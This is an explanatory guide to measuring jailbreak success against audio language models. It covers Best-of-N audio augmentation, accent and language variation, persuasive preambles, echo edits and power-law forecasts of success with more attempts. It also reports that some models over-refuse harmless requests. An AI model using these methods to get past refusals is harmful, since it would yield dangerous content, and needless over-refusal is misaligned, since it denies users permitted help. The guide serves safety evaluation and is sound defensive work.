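For audio, a high score is weak evidence that the augmentations had any effect. At temperature 1, a model can give 100 different replies to 100 identical recordings, so the test could still score close to 1 even if a service filtered out every augmentation. Comparing the result with the same number of attempts on the unaltered recording shows how much the augmentations add.

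### How harmful a reply must be

Even careful human graders can disagree if they use different thresholds. Hughes and colleagues counted as a success any reply with information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete, because small pieces of information can be misused. This threshold suits a developer who wants to know when refusal training fails, but someone estimating practical harm may need a higher one.

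The measured success rate can depend heavily on how much detail a reply must contain to count. Zhang and colleagues regraded replies that their grader had already counted as successes, using three levels. Level 0 replies had structure but no substance, including those that only restated the task. Level 1 replies had some concrete information, and level 2 replies had details that someone could act on. In a test of one defence, Llama 3.1 8B gave successful replies to 67 of 100 requests, but level 2 replies to only 24. For Qwen2.5 7B, the number fell from 22 to 8. More than half of Llama's successful replies were at level 0, so requiring level 2 also excluded some that a human grader would probably have called safe.

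No single threshold works for every kind of harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and usable, while a harassing message can do harm just by existing. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing a reply is, so even instructions that score high may not work.

An evaluator should choose the success threshold before running the test, because the threshold determines when to stop. A run that ends at the first partial answer can't show whether a later attempt would have produced a complete one. A limit on reply length can also affect whether a reply meets the threshold. Hughes and colleagues limited audio models' replies to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which is enough to show that a model has begun to help but may cut off the details needed to meet a higher threshold.

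### What to report

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that other researchers would need to check an attack success rate. For a repeated audio test, a report should state at least:

- what counts as a success, and whether the percentage refers to requests or individual replies
- the grader's version, instructions, filters and score threshold, and its error rates on human-labelled replies from the same kind of test
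- how many flagged replies people reviewed, how many they rejected, and whether the affected runs continued
- the maximum number of attempts, the stopping rule, and the numbers of blocked attempts and failed calls
- the target model's version, temperature, system instructions and reply limit, and which guards were active
- the success rate for unaltered recordings, with one attempt and with N attempts
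- the median share of distinct replies
- which requests the test used and the result for each one

A report should also say whether the evaluator repeated the whole test, because a single run, even one with a hundred replies to each request, doesn't show how much the final percentage would vary between runs. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their full experiment, so they make no claim of statistical significance. Keeping every reply, with access controls for harmful ones, lets other researchers apply a different grader or threshold without attacking the model again.

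## Success rates measured on audio models

The main audio experiment of Hughes and colleagues in 2024, with 159 human-voiced requests and up to 7,200 attempts on each, produced these results:

| Audio model | Attack success rate | Approximate number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 113 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 71% | 113 |
| DiVA | 87% | 138 |

GPT-4o Realtime is the developer interface to the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Its attack success rate is 72% in the introduction to the December 2024 paper and 71% in the results section. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract by Hughes and colleagues repeats the main results for text attacks and adds o1, a reasoning model, to the systems attacked, but includes no audio percentages.

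These success rates are calculated per request, not per recording. The team switched off the optional safety filter in Google's service because an attacker could do the same.

A rate measured on 159 requests is fairly imprecise. If the requests were a random sample, the standard error of a rate $r$ measured on $n$ requests would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}},$$

or about 4 percentage points for Gemini Pro. A test on another sample of the same size could easily give a result 8 points higher or lower. HarmBench isn't a random sample of what attackers ask for, so the rate for real attacks is less certain than that.

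An attacker could also achieve higher rates than those in the table. Hughes and colleagues used another language model to write a preamble that made the target more likely to comply, had a synthetic voice read it before each request, and augmented the whole recording. The preamble raised the success rate after 6,000 attempts from 59.1% to 87.4% on Gemini Pro and from 70.4% to 94.3% on Gemini Flash. With it, the attack needed only 31 attempts on Pro and 24 on Flash to match what it had achieved in 6,000 without it. The team didn't try this on GPT-4o because of the cost.

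Other attacks on the same models often succeeded without random augmentation. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 70.67% success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro for jailbreaks designed specifically for speech, though on a different set of requests.

### Speech compared with text

Hughes and colleagues found that attacks on the Gemini models succeeded more often with speech than with scrambled text. After 6,000 attempts, the success rate on Gemini Pro was 59.1% for speech and 44.7% for text, and on Gemini Flash it was 70.4% for speech and 57.9% for text. On GPT-4o, text attacks succeeded more often, with a rate of 87% compared with 71% for speech after 7,200 attempts.

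This comparison changes both the type of input and the attack, because scrambling letters is a different attack from altering sound. A better way of scrambling text could reverse the result for Gemini. GPT-4o Realtime may also differ from the text version of GPT-4o in ways other than the type of input.

A cleaner comparison gives a model the same words as speech and as text. Hughes and colleagues did this with 164 preambles that had worked on small batches of requests to Gemini Flash. The average success rate on Flash was 33.8% when the preambles were spoken and 5.4% when they were typed. On Gemini Pro, the averages were 5.8% and 1.4%. The team had searched for preambles in both speech and text, and a search in speech would favour those that work in speech. But 161 of the 164 did better on Flash when spoken, so this bias can't explain the whole gap unless the text search contributed almost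 none of them.

The gap is much smaller for plain requests without a preamble. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, and translated them into five other languages. They gave each version to five open audio models as text and as synthetic speech. These are the average success rates for five of the six languages:

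| Language | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.38% | 2.02% |
| Spanish | 3.15% | 5.44% |
| Italian | 4.07% | 6.54% |
| Portuguese | 6.13% | 6.29% |
| German | 3.92% | 12.31% |

Across the six languages in the paper, speech attacks succeeded 6.23% of the time on average and text attacks 3.86%, a ratio of 1.6. The paper's abstract reports a ratio of 3.1 for multilingual attacks, but that figure is for German alone. Speech had no advantage in English, which agrees with OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, where refusals carried over well from text to clean synthetic English speech.

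Neither translation nor speech alone explains the German result. Translating the typed English requests into German raised the success rate by about 1.5 points, and speaking them in English slightly lowered it, but speaking them in German raised it by about 10 points. Roh and colleagues suggest that the models had little safety training on audio and that small transcription errors might help requests get past refusals learned from text.

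Training a model on audio may also weaken its refusals of typed requests. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes early experiments in which typed jailbreaks worked more often on Qwen2-Audio than on the text model it was built from. The paper interprets this as a sign that the audio training interfered with the safety training. If so, comparing spoken requests to an audio model with typed requests to its original text model would overstate the effect of the sound itself. Sending both kinds of request to the same audio model would avoid this problem.

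### Ten open models in 2026

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues published a much shorter test of ten newer open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. A synthetic voice read all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, another public test set.

The researchers ran Best-of-N twice, each time with up to 20 attempts per request, starting with the unaltered recording. One run used signal augmentation. The other used speaker variation, in which the request is synthesised again with a different accent, emotion, age, gender, speaking rate or, in this study, language. For comparison, they also had a language model rewrite each request as a role-play, which they submitted once.

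| Audio model | Plain speech, 1 attempt | Signal augmentation, 20 attempts | Speaker variation, 20 attempts | Fictional framing, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 37.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% | 55% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 1% | 24% | 45% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1% | 6% | 12% | 9% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 40% | 66% | 86% |

On average, 19 extra attempts with signal augmentation tripled the success rate of plain speech, and speaker variation raised it more than sixfold. But few of the models were close to the average. Signal augmentation worked on 62 of the 100 requests to NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 and only one to Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. Fictional framing almost always failed on Audio Flamingo 3 but was the strongest attack on Qwen3-Omni. An evaluator who tested only signal augmentation would conclude that Qwen3-Omni is very robust, even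 though rewording the request once gets past its refusals 45% of the time.

The averages also understate how well fictional framing works, because it had only one attempt. Two other kinds of rewriting were less successful. Adding instructions to ignore the rules reached a success rate of 17.6%, and burying the request among harmless tasks reached 16.5%.

An attack's success rate can also be low because the model refuses too much. MOSS-Audio-4B, which had the lowest success rate for speaker variation, refused 56% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, compared with an average of 17.1% for the ten models. Mistral's Voxtral Small refused only 1% of them and was the most vulnerable model overall.

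### Why the 2024 and 2026 figures aren't comparable

The 22.3% for signal augmentation in 2026 is far below the 59% to 87% of 2024, but it doesn't show that audio models have become safer. The two tests differed in almost every part of their design:

| | Hughes and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 159 from HarmBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Voices | People | Speech synthesiser |
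| Models | Three commercial, one open | Ten open |
| Maximum attempts | 7,200 | 20 |
| Choice of tokens | Random, at temperature 1 | Always the most likely token |
| Reply limit | 200 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What counts as success | Any relevant information, even if incomplete | Specific or directly requested harmful content |
| Human review | Every flagged reply | A sample of replies |

The number of attempts is the largest difference, at 360 to 1, and Feng and colleagues' changes to the sound were also milder.

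Token selection also affects success rates. At temperature 1, both the new sound and the random draw of tokens can change the result of each attempt. Feng and colleagues removed nearly all of the randomness in the tokens by always taking the most likely one. This makes their test better at isolating the effect of the sound, but it probably understates what an attacker could achieve against a service that samples its replies.

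Other differences tend to raise success rates. A reply limit of 1,024 tokens gives a model more room to produce harmful detail than a limit of 200. Smaller open models may also have weaker safety training than commercial ones. Finding out whether models have improved would require testing the old and new models with the same procedure, requests and grader.

### When a new voice becomes a new request

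The 45.8% for speaker variation was measured mostly on recordings in languages other than English, so it doesn't isolate the effect of accent and emotion. Feng and colleagues used ten languages, with machine translation for the nine other than English. Of the 2,000 recordings, 283 were in English, and 100 of those were the unaltered first attempts. On average, each request had fewer than two English recordings with a changed voice and about 17 recordings in other languages.

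Much of the success could thus come from translation. The team examined which languages, accents and emotions appeared among the successful recordings and found a wide spread. They warn that a feature's share of these recordings doesn't measure how well it works, because the share also depends on how often the feature was sampled.

Whether a translated request counts as an augmentation depends on whether an augmentation must preserve the words or only the intent. An accent changes the sound of the words, while a good translation replaces them all but keeps the intent. The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker, who can easily translate a harmful answer back from Korean, but a developer needs to know which change caused the failure. If typed Korean requests jailbreak the model as often as spoken ones, the model needs more safety training in Korean, and training it on more varied voices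 won't help much.

Feng and colleagues also applied their transcription check to these recordings, comparing the transcripts with the translated text. Across a sample of 40 recordings per language, the average error rate was below 6% in nine languages and 29.2% in Italian. This check catches bad speech synthesis, but a mistranslated request would pass if the synthesiser read it clearly.

A more informative test would measure success rates separately for the typed translation, the translation spoken in a neutral voice, and the English request spoken in different voices, with the same number of attempts for each.

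Roh and colleagues tested jailbreaks spoken in two kinds of accented English. For what they called natural accents, they used synthetic voices trained on English from places such as Kenya, Nigeria, Singapore and Australia. For synthetic accents, they had voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, read English text. The average success rate was 2.54% for the natural accents and 11.42% for the synthetic ones.

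The natural-accent figure is close to the 2.02% for American English, so these accents made little difference on clean recordings. Results for the synthetic accents varied widely. Roh and colleagues' figures imply an average of about 3% for the Chinese voice and about 19% for the Japanese one. A voice built for Japanese may pronounce English as few Japanese speakers do, and may make some words unintelligible. The 11.42% figure is therefore weak evidence about how models treat people with those accents.

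In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng and colleagues used imitations of celebrities' accents, which could change the character of the voice as well as the accent. Feng and colleagues report in their survey of this work that some of these accents made the SALMONN models notably less safe. In the 2024 sweeps, accents and emotional tones also had small effects, although results varied somewhat more on DiVA than on the Gemini models.

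### Emotion and speaking style

Emotion is easier to isolate, because a synthesiser can read the same English words in several tones. Feng and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which attacks were more successful with moderately expressed emotion than with other levels. They also describe *StyleBreak*, which found that changing a speaker's apparent age, gender and other attributes made models substantially more vulnerable than plain speech did. Promptfoo's *LAM Speech Style Jailbreak*, an entry in a database of published attacks, lists versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the affected models.

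Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, tested five speaking styles based on psychological research into persuasion, including an authoritative one, an urgent one and a warm one. They started with a known text jailbreak that hides a request inside nested stories, and compared the typed version with the most successful of the five spoken versions:

| Audio model | AdvBench: text, speech | JailbreakBench: text, speech | MaliciousInstruct: text, speech |
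|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4%, 57.9% | 40.0%, 66.7% | 43.0%, 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2%, 88.7% | 84.0%, 88.3% | 73.0%, 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9%, 84.6% | 76.7%, 70.3% | 93.0%, 86.0% |

Speech attacks succeeded more often than text attacks on both commercial models and less often on the open one. But the speech figure is the best of five results and the text figure is a single result, which favours speech even if style has no effect. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a persuasive tone from the effect of using speech instead of text.

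Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of tone. They ran an attack that rewrites the request and reads it aloud over 30 rounds, first in a standard voice and then with the best-scoring style carried forward from each round. On AdvBench, the styles raised the success rate from 89.0% to 95.0% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 89.6% to 98.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the styles raised the rate on two test sets and lowered it on the third. Persuasive delivery may add a few percentage points to an attack that already works, but choosing among several styles could account for some of the gain.

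### Simple edits with large effects

Two studies report far larger effects from single edits than Hughes and colleagues or Cheng and colleagues found. Both studies used ordinary acoustic edits, so the disagreement matters when deciding what to test.

Roh and colleagues found the largest effects with reverberation. Software adds reverberation by combining a recording $x$ with an impulse response $h$, which describes how a space or device responds to a single click:

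$$x_{\text{reverb}}(t) = \sum_{\tau} x(\tau)\,h(t-\tau)$$

Reverberation adds a fading trail of copies after every sound in the recording. With an impulse response taken from an electric guitar, the average jailbreak success rate for American English rose from 2.0% to 17.6%, and the rate for German requests to Qwen2-Audio rose from 9.7% to 57.8%. With an ordinary room's reverberation, the rate for Kenyan-accented requests to MERaLiON, a model from Singapore, rose from 4.0% to 61.3%.

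Hughes and colleagues found almost no effect from reverberation on three models, including DiVA, but Roh and colleagues measured an increase in the attack success rate on DiVA from about 1% to 14.6% for English with the guitar effect. The two studies used different impulse responses, requests and graders. Roh and colleagues counted a reply as a success if the guard model Llama Guard 3 classified it as unsafe. They report checks of its accuracy, but a guard model may flag a reply that only repeats or transcribes the request, and a model confused by heavy reverberation may well produce such a reply. It will remain unclear how much of the increase is real until people read a sample of the flagged replies.

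In *Beyond Text* (2025), Kumar, Jena and colleagues tested GPT-4o's audio version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. They used a synthetic voice and edited its speed, pitch, volume or echo. They do not describe repeated attempts.

Success rates depended heavily on the subject of the request. For 60 requests about general harms such as crime, weapons and hate speech, most edits succeeded less than 10% of the time. For 100 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, plain speech succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4o, and adding an echo raised this to 74%. With an echo, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 75%. The child sexual exploitation category had only 30 requests, and changing the speed succeeded on 19 of them (63.3%) on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

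The result for general harms fits the earlier studies, which mostly used such requests and found that single edits had little effect on commercial models. The result for weapons of mass destruction is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues generated those requests with software that can phrase them as fiction, role-play or coding tasks, so some may have contained a jailbreak before any audio edit. GPT-4.1 graded whether each reply was inappropriate, and a reply can be inappropriate without containing usable help. Small edits may also work better on technical requests that a model is already close to answering.

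Kumar and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o refused all the same requests when they were given as text. But they ran the text test on the version of GPT-4o that takes images, not the audio version. The increase in success rate from 25% to 74% within the audio version is better evidence that the echo helped.

Effects on older open models often fail to appear on commercial ones. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* reports that adding random noise alongside a typed jailbreak made it work better on Qwen2-Audio, and that longer noise worked better still. Neither noise nor silence had any effect on Gemini. The paper gives no success rates for these early trials. The researchers spent considerable time looking for combinations that would transfer before giving up.

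### Choosing a benchmark

Public benchmarks measure different things. Some use a synthetic voice to read jailbreaks written for text. A high success rate on these means that the wording still works when spoken, but it is little evidence of how well augmentation works. Others keep the request the same and change how it sounds.

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* mainly changes the sound. AJailBench, from *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), contains both spoken text jailbreaks and altered sound. *JALMBench*, by Peng and colleagues, is the largest of these collections, with 245,355 recordings covering eight types of attack, including Best-of-N.

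An average over a whole benchmark combines these attacks, so the proportion of each can determine which model looks safest. In Feng and colleagues' results, Audio Flamingo and Qwen3-Omni would swap ranks depending on whether the benchmark had more altered recordings or more fictional ones. It is better to report each kind of attack separately, with the number of attempts for each.

The benchmark results above provide little evidence about the newest commercial voice models, because the most recent ones in these studies are versions of Gemini 2.5. OpenAI tested its GPT-Live models with perturbed audio in 2026 but published no separate success rate, so the 2024 figures are still useful mainly for showing what thousands of attempts could do to the models of that time.

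### Unequal safety across voices

If safety training works better for some voices than others, the gap also affects many people who never attempt a jailbreak. Someone in distress who asks about self-harm should get the same careful answer in any accent. A parent may rely on a voice assistant to refuse certain requests from a child, whose voice differs from most adults'.

Roh and colleagues' data suggest that a gap between accents may appear only when the audio is poor. On clean recordings, natural accents and American English had similar success rates. With the guitar reverberation, the rate was 17.6% for American English and averaged 35.4% for the natural accents, with a high of 40.9% for Kenyan English. The doubts about the grader apply here too, and the groups don't appear to contain identical sets of requests. But people use voice assistants in echoing kitchens and stairwells, so a developer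 who compares accents only on clean recordings could miss a real difference.

Synthetic voices are a poor substitute for real speakers in such a comparison. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings may not capture natural variation in accent, spontaneous speech or real microphones. Recording several people per accent would also help separate the effect of an accent from that of one person's voice.

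A model or guard that treats unusual sound as suspicious could also refuse harmless requests more often when the speaker has a strong accent or speech impairment, a risk that Kumar and colleagues raise for aggressive filtering. Feng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only with a neutral English voice, so their 17.1% average may not hold for other speakers. An evaluator can test this by having groups of people with different voices read the same harmless requests and comparing their refusal rates.

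## How success grows with the number of attempts

A test with 1,000 attempts per request can also show how an attacker with only 10 or 100 attempts would have done. Predicting the result of 10,000 attempts is harder because it depends on the requests for which every attempt failed, and the test shows little about those except that they are hard to jailbreak.

### Estimating the curve from stored attempts

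Suppose an evaluator makes $M$ attempts on a request, without stopping at the first success, and $k$ of them succeed. An attacker with only $N$ attempts could have made any $N$ of those $M$. There are $\binom{M}{N}$ ways to choose them, and $\binom{M-k}{N}$ of those ways include no success. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-\frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}.$$

If fewer than $N$ attempts failed, every choice of $N$ attempts includes a success, so the chance is 1. Averaging this chance over all requests gives the success rate at $N$. Zhang and colleagues use this formula for their text attacks.

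With two successes in 100 attempts, the formula gives 19.1% for $N$ = 10 and 75.3% for $N$ = 50. It has no systematic error as long as $N$ is no larger than $M$. Putting the observed 2% into $1-(1-p)^N$ instead gives 18.3% and 63.6%, and this method's estimates are too low on average.

The stored attempts also show how quickly a request tends to break. If $k$ of $M$ attempts succeed and their order is random, the first success comes on average at attempt $(M+1)/(k+1)$, or about 20 for four successes in 100. Zhang and colleagues report the median of this number over the requests that broke at least once. Leaving out the unbroken requests makes an attack look faster than it is, so the median should be reported with the success rate.

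Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success, so they couldn't use the exact formula. Instead, they used bootstrap resampling, which reuses stored results to imitate repeated runs. For each request, they drew stored outcomes at random without replacement until they drew the success. They simulated 100 runs this way and plotted the mean success rate at each N, with the standard deviation as the error bar.

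This makes the start of the curve too high. If a request first succeeded on attempt $n$, its record contains one success in $n$ outcomes, so a simulated run succeeds on its first draw with probability $1/n$. When the true success rate per attempt, $p$, is 1%, $1/n$ averages about 4.7% because a few early successes pull the average up. Hughes and colleagues left out the first five points when they fitted a formula to the curve, which should remove the largest errors.

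Their error bars reflect chance variation between attempts, but not the choice of requests. Zhang and colleagues resampled both the requests and the attempts. In one test, 67 of 100 requests jailbroke the model at least once, and their 95% interval ran from 51% to 70%. The interval extends further below 67% than above it, probably because resampling can drop a request's only successful attempt but can't add one to a request that had none.

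### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that one formula fitted most of their curves for text, images and audio. If $r_N$ is the success rate at N, then

$$-\log(r_N) = aN^{-b},$$

where the logarithm is natural and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law, because the right-hand side is a fixed power of $N$. Taking logarithms again gives

$$\log(-\log r_N) = \log a - b\log N,$$

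which is a straight line, so ordinary linear regression can find both constants. The team spaced the values of N evenly on a logarithmic scale. With every value of N included, the many points at the right-hand end would have dominated the fit.

The constant $b$ sets how fast the attack's success rate rises with more attempts, and $a$ sets the starting success rate. Hughes and colleagues found that $b$ was similar for many models, while $a$ varied a lot.

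Suppose a hypothetical attack succeeds on 30% of requests within 100 attempts and 50% within 1,000. The values of $-\log r_N$ are 1.204 and 0.693, so making ten times as many attempts multiplied the value by 0.576. Since $10^{-b}$ = 0.576, $b$ is about 0.24. Another tenfold increase gives 0.693 × 0.576 = 0.399, and $e^{-0.399}$ is 0.67, so the forecast success rate within 10,000 attempts is 67%.

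Returns diminish quickly after that. The same formula gives 79% at 100,000 attempts, and reaching 95% would take about 52 million attempts per request.

Real data follow the formula closely. For text attacks, Hughes and colleagues list success rates at several values of N, so the same calculation can be checked against the measured rate at 10,000 attempts:

| Model attacked with text | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 by the power law | 10,000 measured |
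|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 50.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 93.7% | 92.5% |

All six are within 1.3 percentage points. This tests the curve's shape but is not a true forecast, because the rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts come from simulated runs that use the full record of up to 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 would not have that record.

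### Forecasts from 1,000 attempts

Hughes and colleagues also forecast success rates at higher numbers of attempts, using only the first 1,000 attempts on each request. Their forecasts for audio at 7,200 attempts were off by 2.5 percentage points on average. The average error was 4.4 points for text at 10,000 attempts and 6.3 points for images at 7,200.

The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. The team attributes this mainly to the resampling. A simulated run can only reuse successes that happened, so a request that failed in all 1,000 attempts also fails in every simulation, as if its $p$ were exactly zero. If its true $p$ is 1 in 2,000, it has a 61% chance of failing in all 1,000 attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000. Treating such requests as impossible flattens the simulated curve towards its right-hand end, which makes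 the fitted line too shallow.

To correct this, the team gave each unbroken request a small random $p$. The values ranged from about one thirtieth of the lowest $p$ estimated for any broken request up to that lowest $p$. The team chose the width of this range using a separate run on GPT-4o mini.

For text, the correction reduced the error from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The errors also shrank on the two Gemini models, but the forecasts went from too low to too high. For images, the corrected forecasts were too high by 32 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points on Gemini Pro. Both models were more robust than GPT-4o mini, and their unbroken requests were evidently much harder than the correction allowed for.

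So the forecast depends heavily on a guess about requests for which no attempt has succeeded. Improving that guess requires some explanation of why the curve is a power law.

### How many exponentials make a power law

The power law is surprising because no single request follows one. For a request with a fixed $p$, the probability that $N$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially. If every request in the invented example had the same $p$, 30% success at 100 attempts would imply $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%, at 1,000, but the example has 50%.

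Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on the original attack, explained this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For each request, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows. But requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones succeed early and those that remain are harder on average, so the overall success rate grows more and more slowly.

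For this to produce a power law, the hard requests must thin out at a steady rate. Imagine that half of all requests have a $p$ of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on, with each group ten times harder and half as large as the one before:

| Attempts | Unbroken share of the group with $p$ = 1% | Unbroken share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
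| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 8% |

The unbroken share of the single group falls almost to zero between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The overall unbroken share only halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, because each increase breaks most of one group and barely affects the smaller, harder groups. This decline is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $f(p)$ be the density of requests at each value of $p$. If $f(p)$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ as $p$ approaches zero, then $-\log r_N$ falls as $N^{-b}$ for large $N$. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Easy requests affect the start of the curve but not its eventual slope.

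The team checked the theory on Hughes and colleagues' data and on language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. In both, results for individual requests or problems followed exponential curves, while the average followed a power law. Attacks on Llama 3 8B were an exception because their success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to every request succeeding within the budget of attempts, which left no tail of very hard requests. But Hughes and colleagues reported a 94% success rate on their Llama 8B model after human review, so the reviewers may have rejected some of those successes.

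Because requests vary in difficulty, putting an average $p$ into the formula for repeated attempts overstates success. Suppose half the requests have a $p$ of 2% and the other half can't be jailbroken. The average is 1%, which gives 63% success at 100 attempts, but the true figure is 43%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on language models' reasoning, makes the same point about repeated attempts at problems.

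### Which requests are hard

This explanation requires some requests to be consistently harder to break than others, not just harder by chance in a particular run. Hughes and colleagues tested this for text by ranking requests by the number of attempts each needed, with unbroken ones tied for last. They then compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

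Correlations between different models were typically 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 0.78 and 0.86 for repeated runs on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Switching models therefore changed the ranking only a little more than rerunning the test did. The exception was a version of Llama 3 trained with a defence called circuit breaking, which interrupts harmful output from inside the model. Its correlations with other models were only 0.3 to 0.5, so the defence seems to change which requests are hard as well as how hard they are.

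For audio, the team compared the rankings from its 480 fixed combinations of augmentations. The correlation between Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro was 0.58 for human recordings, 0.73 for a standard synthetic voice, and 0.65 and 0.66 for synthetic voices with Portuguese and Chinese accents. It was 0.92 for a nervous voice and 1.00 for a laughing one. The perfect correlation is hard to believe because both measurements are noisy. Many requests probably had no successes on either model and so tied at the same difficulty. The figure for human recordings is the safest to rely on, and it suggests that difficulty carries over between audio models, but less reliably than between text models. Across text, images and audio, the correlations were moderate.

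A request that needs more attempts than most on one model probably does on another too, but the number can differ by several orders of magnitude, even between runs. An evaluator can use an old test to choose hard requests for a new one, but not to predict how many attempts they will need.

Within a run, the number of attempts needed for a request to succeed was spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. About as many requests first succeeded between attempts 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. This helps with planning, because each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of successes. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the test has a limited number of requests.

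Difficulty also depends on the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because people design benchmarks to span a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to notice and publish a neat pattern. Removing the easiest requests or adding very hard ones can change the curve without any change to the model. An exponent measured on HarmBench therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model, the attack and the grader.

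### The Beta distribution

To turn the explanation into a forecast, an evaluator needs a formula for how $p$ varies between requests. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this density:

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(\alpha,\beta)=\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}\,dp.$$

$B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density is highest near zero, so many requests are very hard. A larger $\beta$ makes high values of $p$ rarer.

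The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^N$ only raises the power of $1-p$ from $\beta-1$ to $\beta+N-1$, so the integral has the same form as before:

$$U_N=\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The function $B$ can be written with the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole:

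$$U_N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

For large $N$, the second fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, which leaves

$$U_N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The unbroken share therefore falls as a power law with exponent $\alpha$, and $\beta$ affects only the constant in front. We can check this with $\alpha=\beta=1$, which makes every value of $p$ equally likely. The exact formula then gives $1/(N+1)$ and the approximation gives $1/N$.

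With $\alpha$ = 0.4 and $\beta$ = 4, the average $p$ is about 9%. The success rate is 74% at 100 attempts, 89% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. If every request had that average $p$, the success rate would exceed 99.9% at 100 attempts.

This power law differs slightly from the one Hughes and colleagues fitted, which applies to $-\log r_N$, while the Beta formula applies to the unbroken share, $1-r_N$. These quantities are almost equal when success is near 100%, but not when it is 30% or 50%. In the invented example, a power law for the unbroken share would take it from 70% to 50% to 36%, so the forecast success rate at 10,000 attempts would be 64% instead of 67%. The gap grows to 5 points by 100,000 attempts. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which version is right.

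### Forecasting from 100 attempts

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the Beta distribution to forecast attack success from much smaller tests. They are a different team from the one that tested ten open audio models. Their method, SABER, has three steps.

An evaluator first makes $n$ attempts on every request and counts the successes, $k$, for each. A computer then finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. Under the Beta distribution, the probability of $k$ successes in $n$ attempts is

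$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(\alpha+k,\;\beta+n-k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The last step takes the measured success rate at $n$ and extends it to a larger number, $N$, using the fitted $\alpha$:

$$\hat r_N = 1-(1-r_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The second step avoids the flaw in the simulated runs by treating zero successes in 100 attempts as evidence that $p$ is probably small, not that the request is unbreakable. The last step starts from a measured success rate, so it doesn't need $\beta$, and errors in the fitted distribution do less harm.

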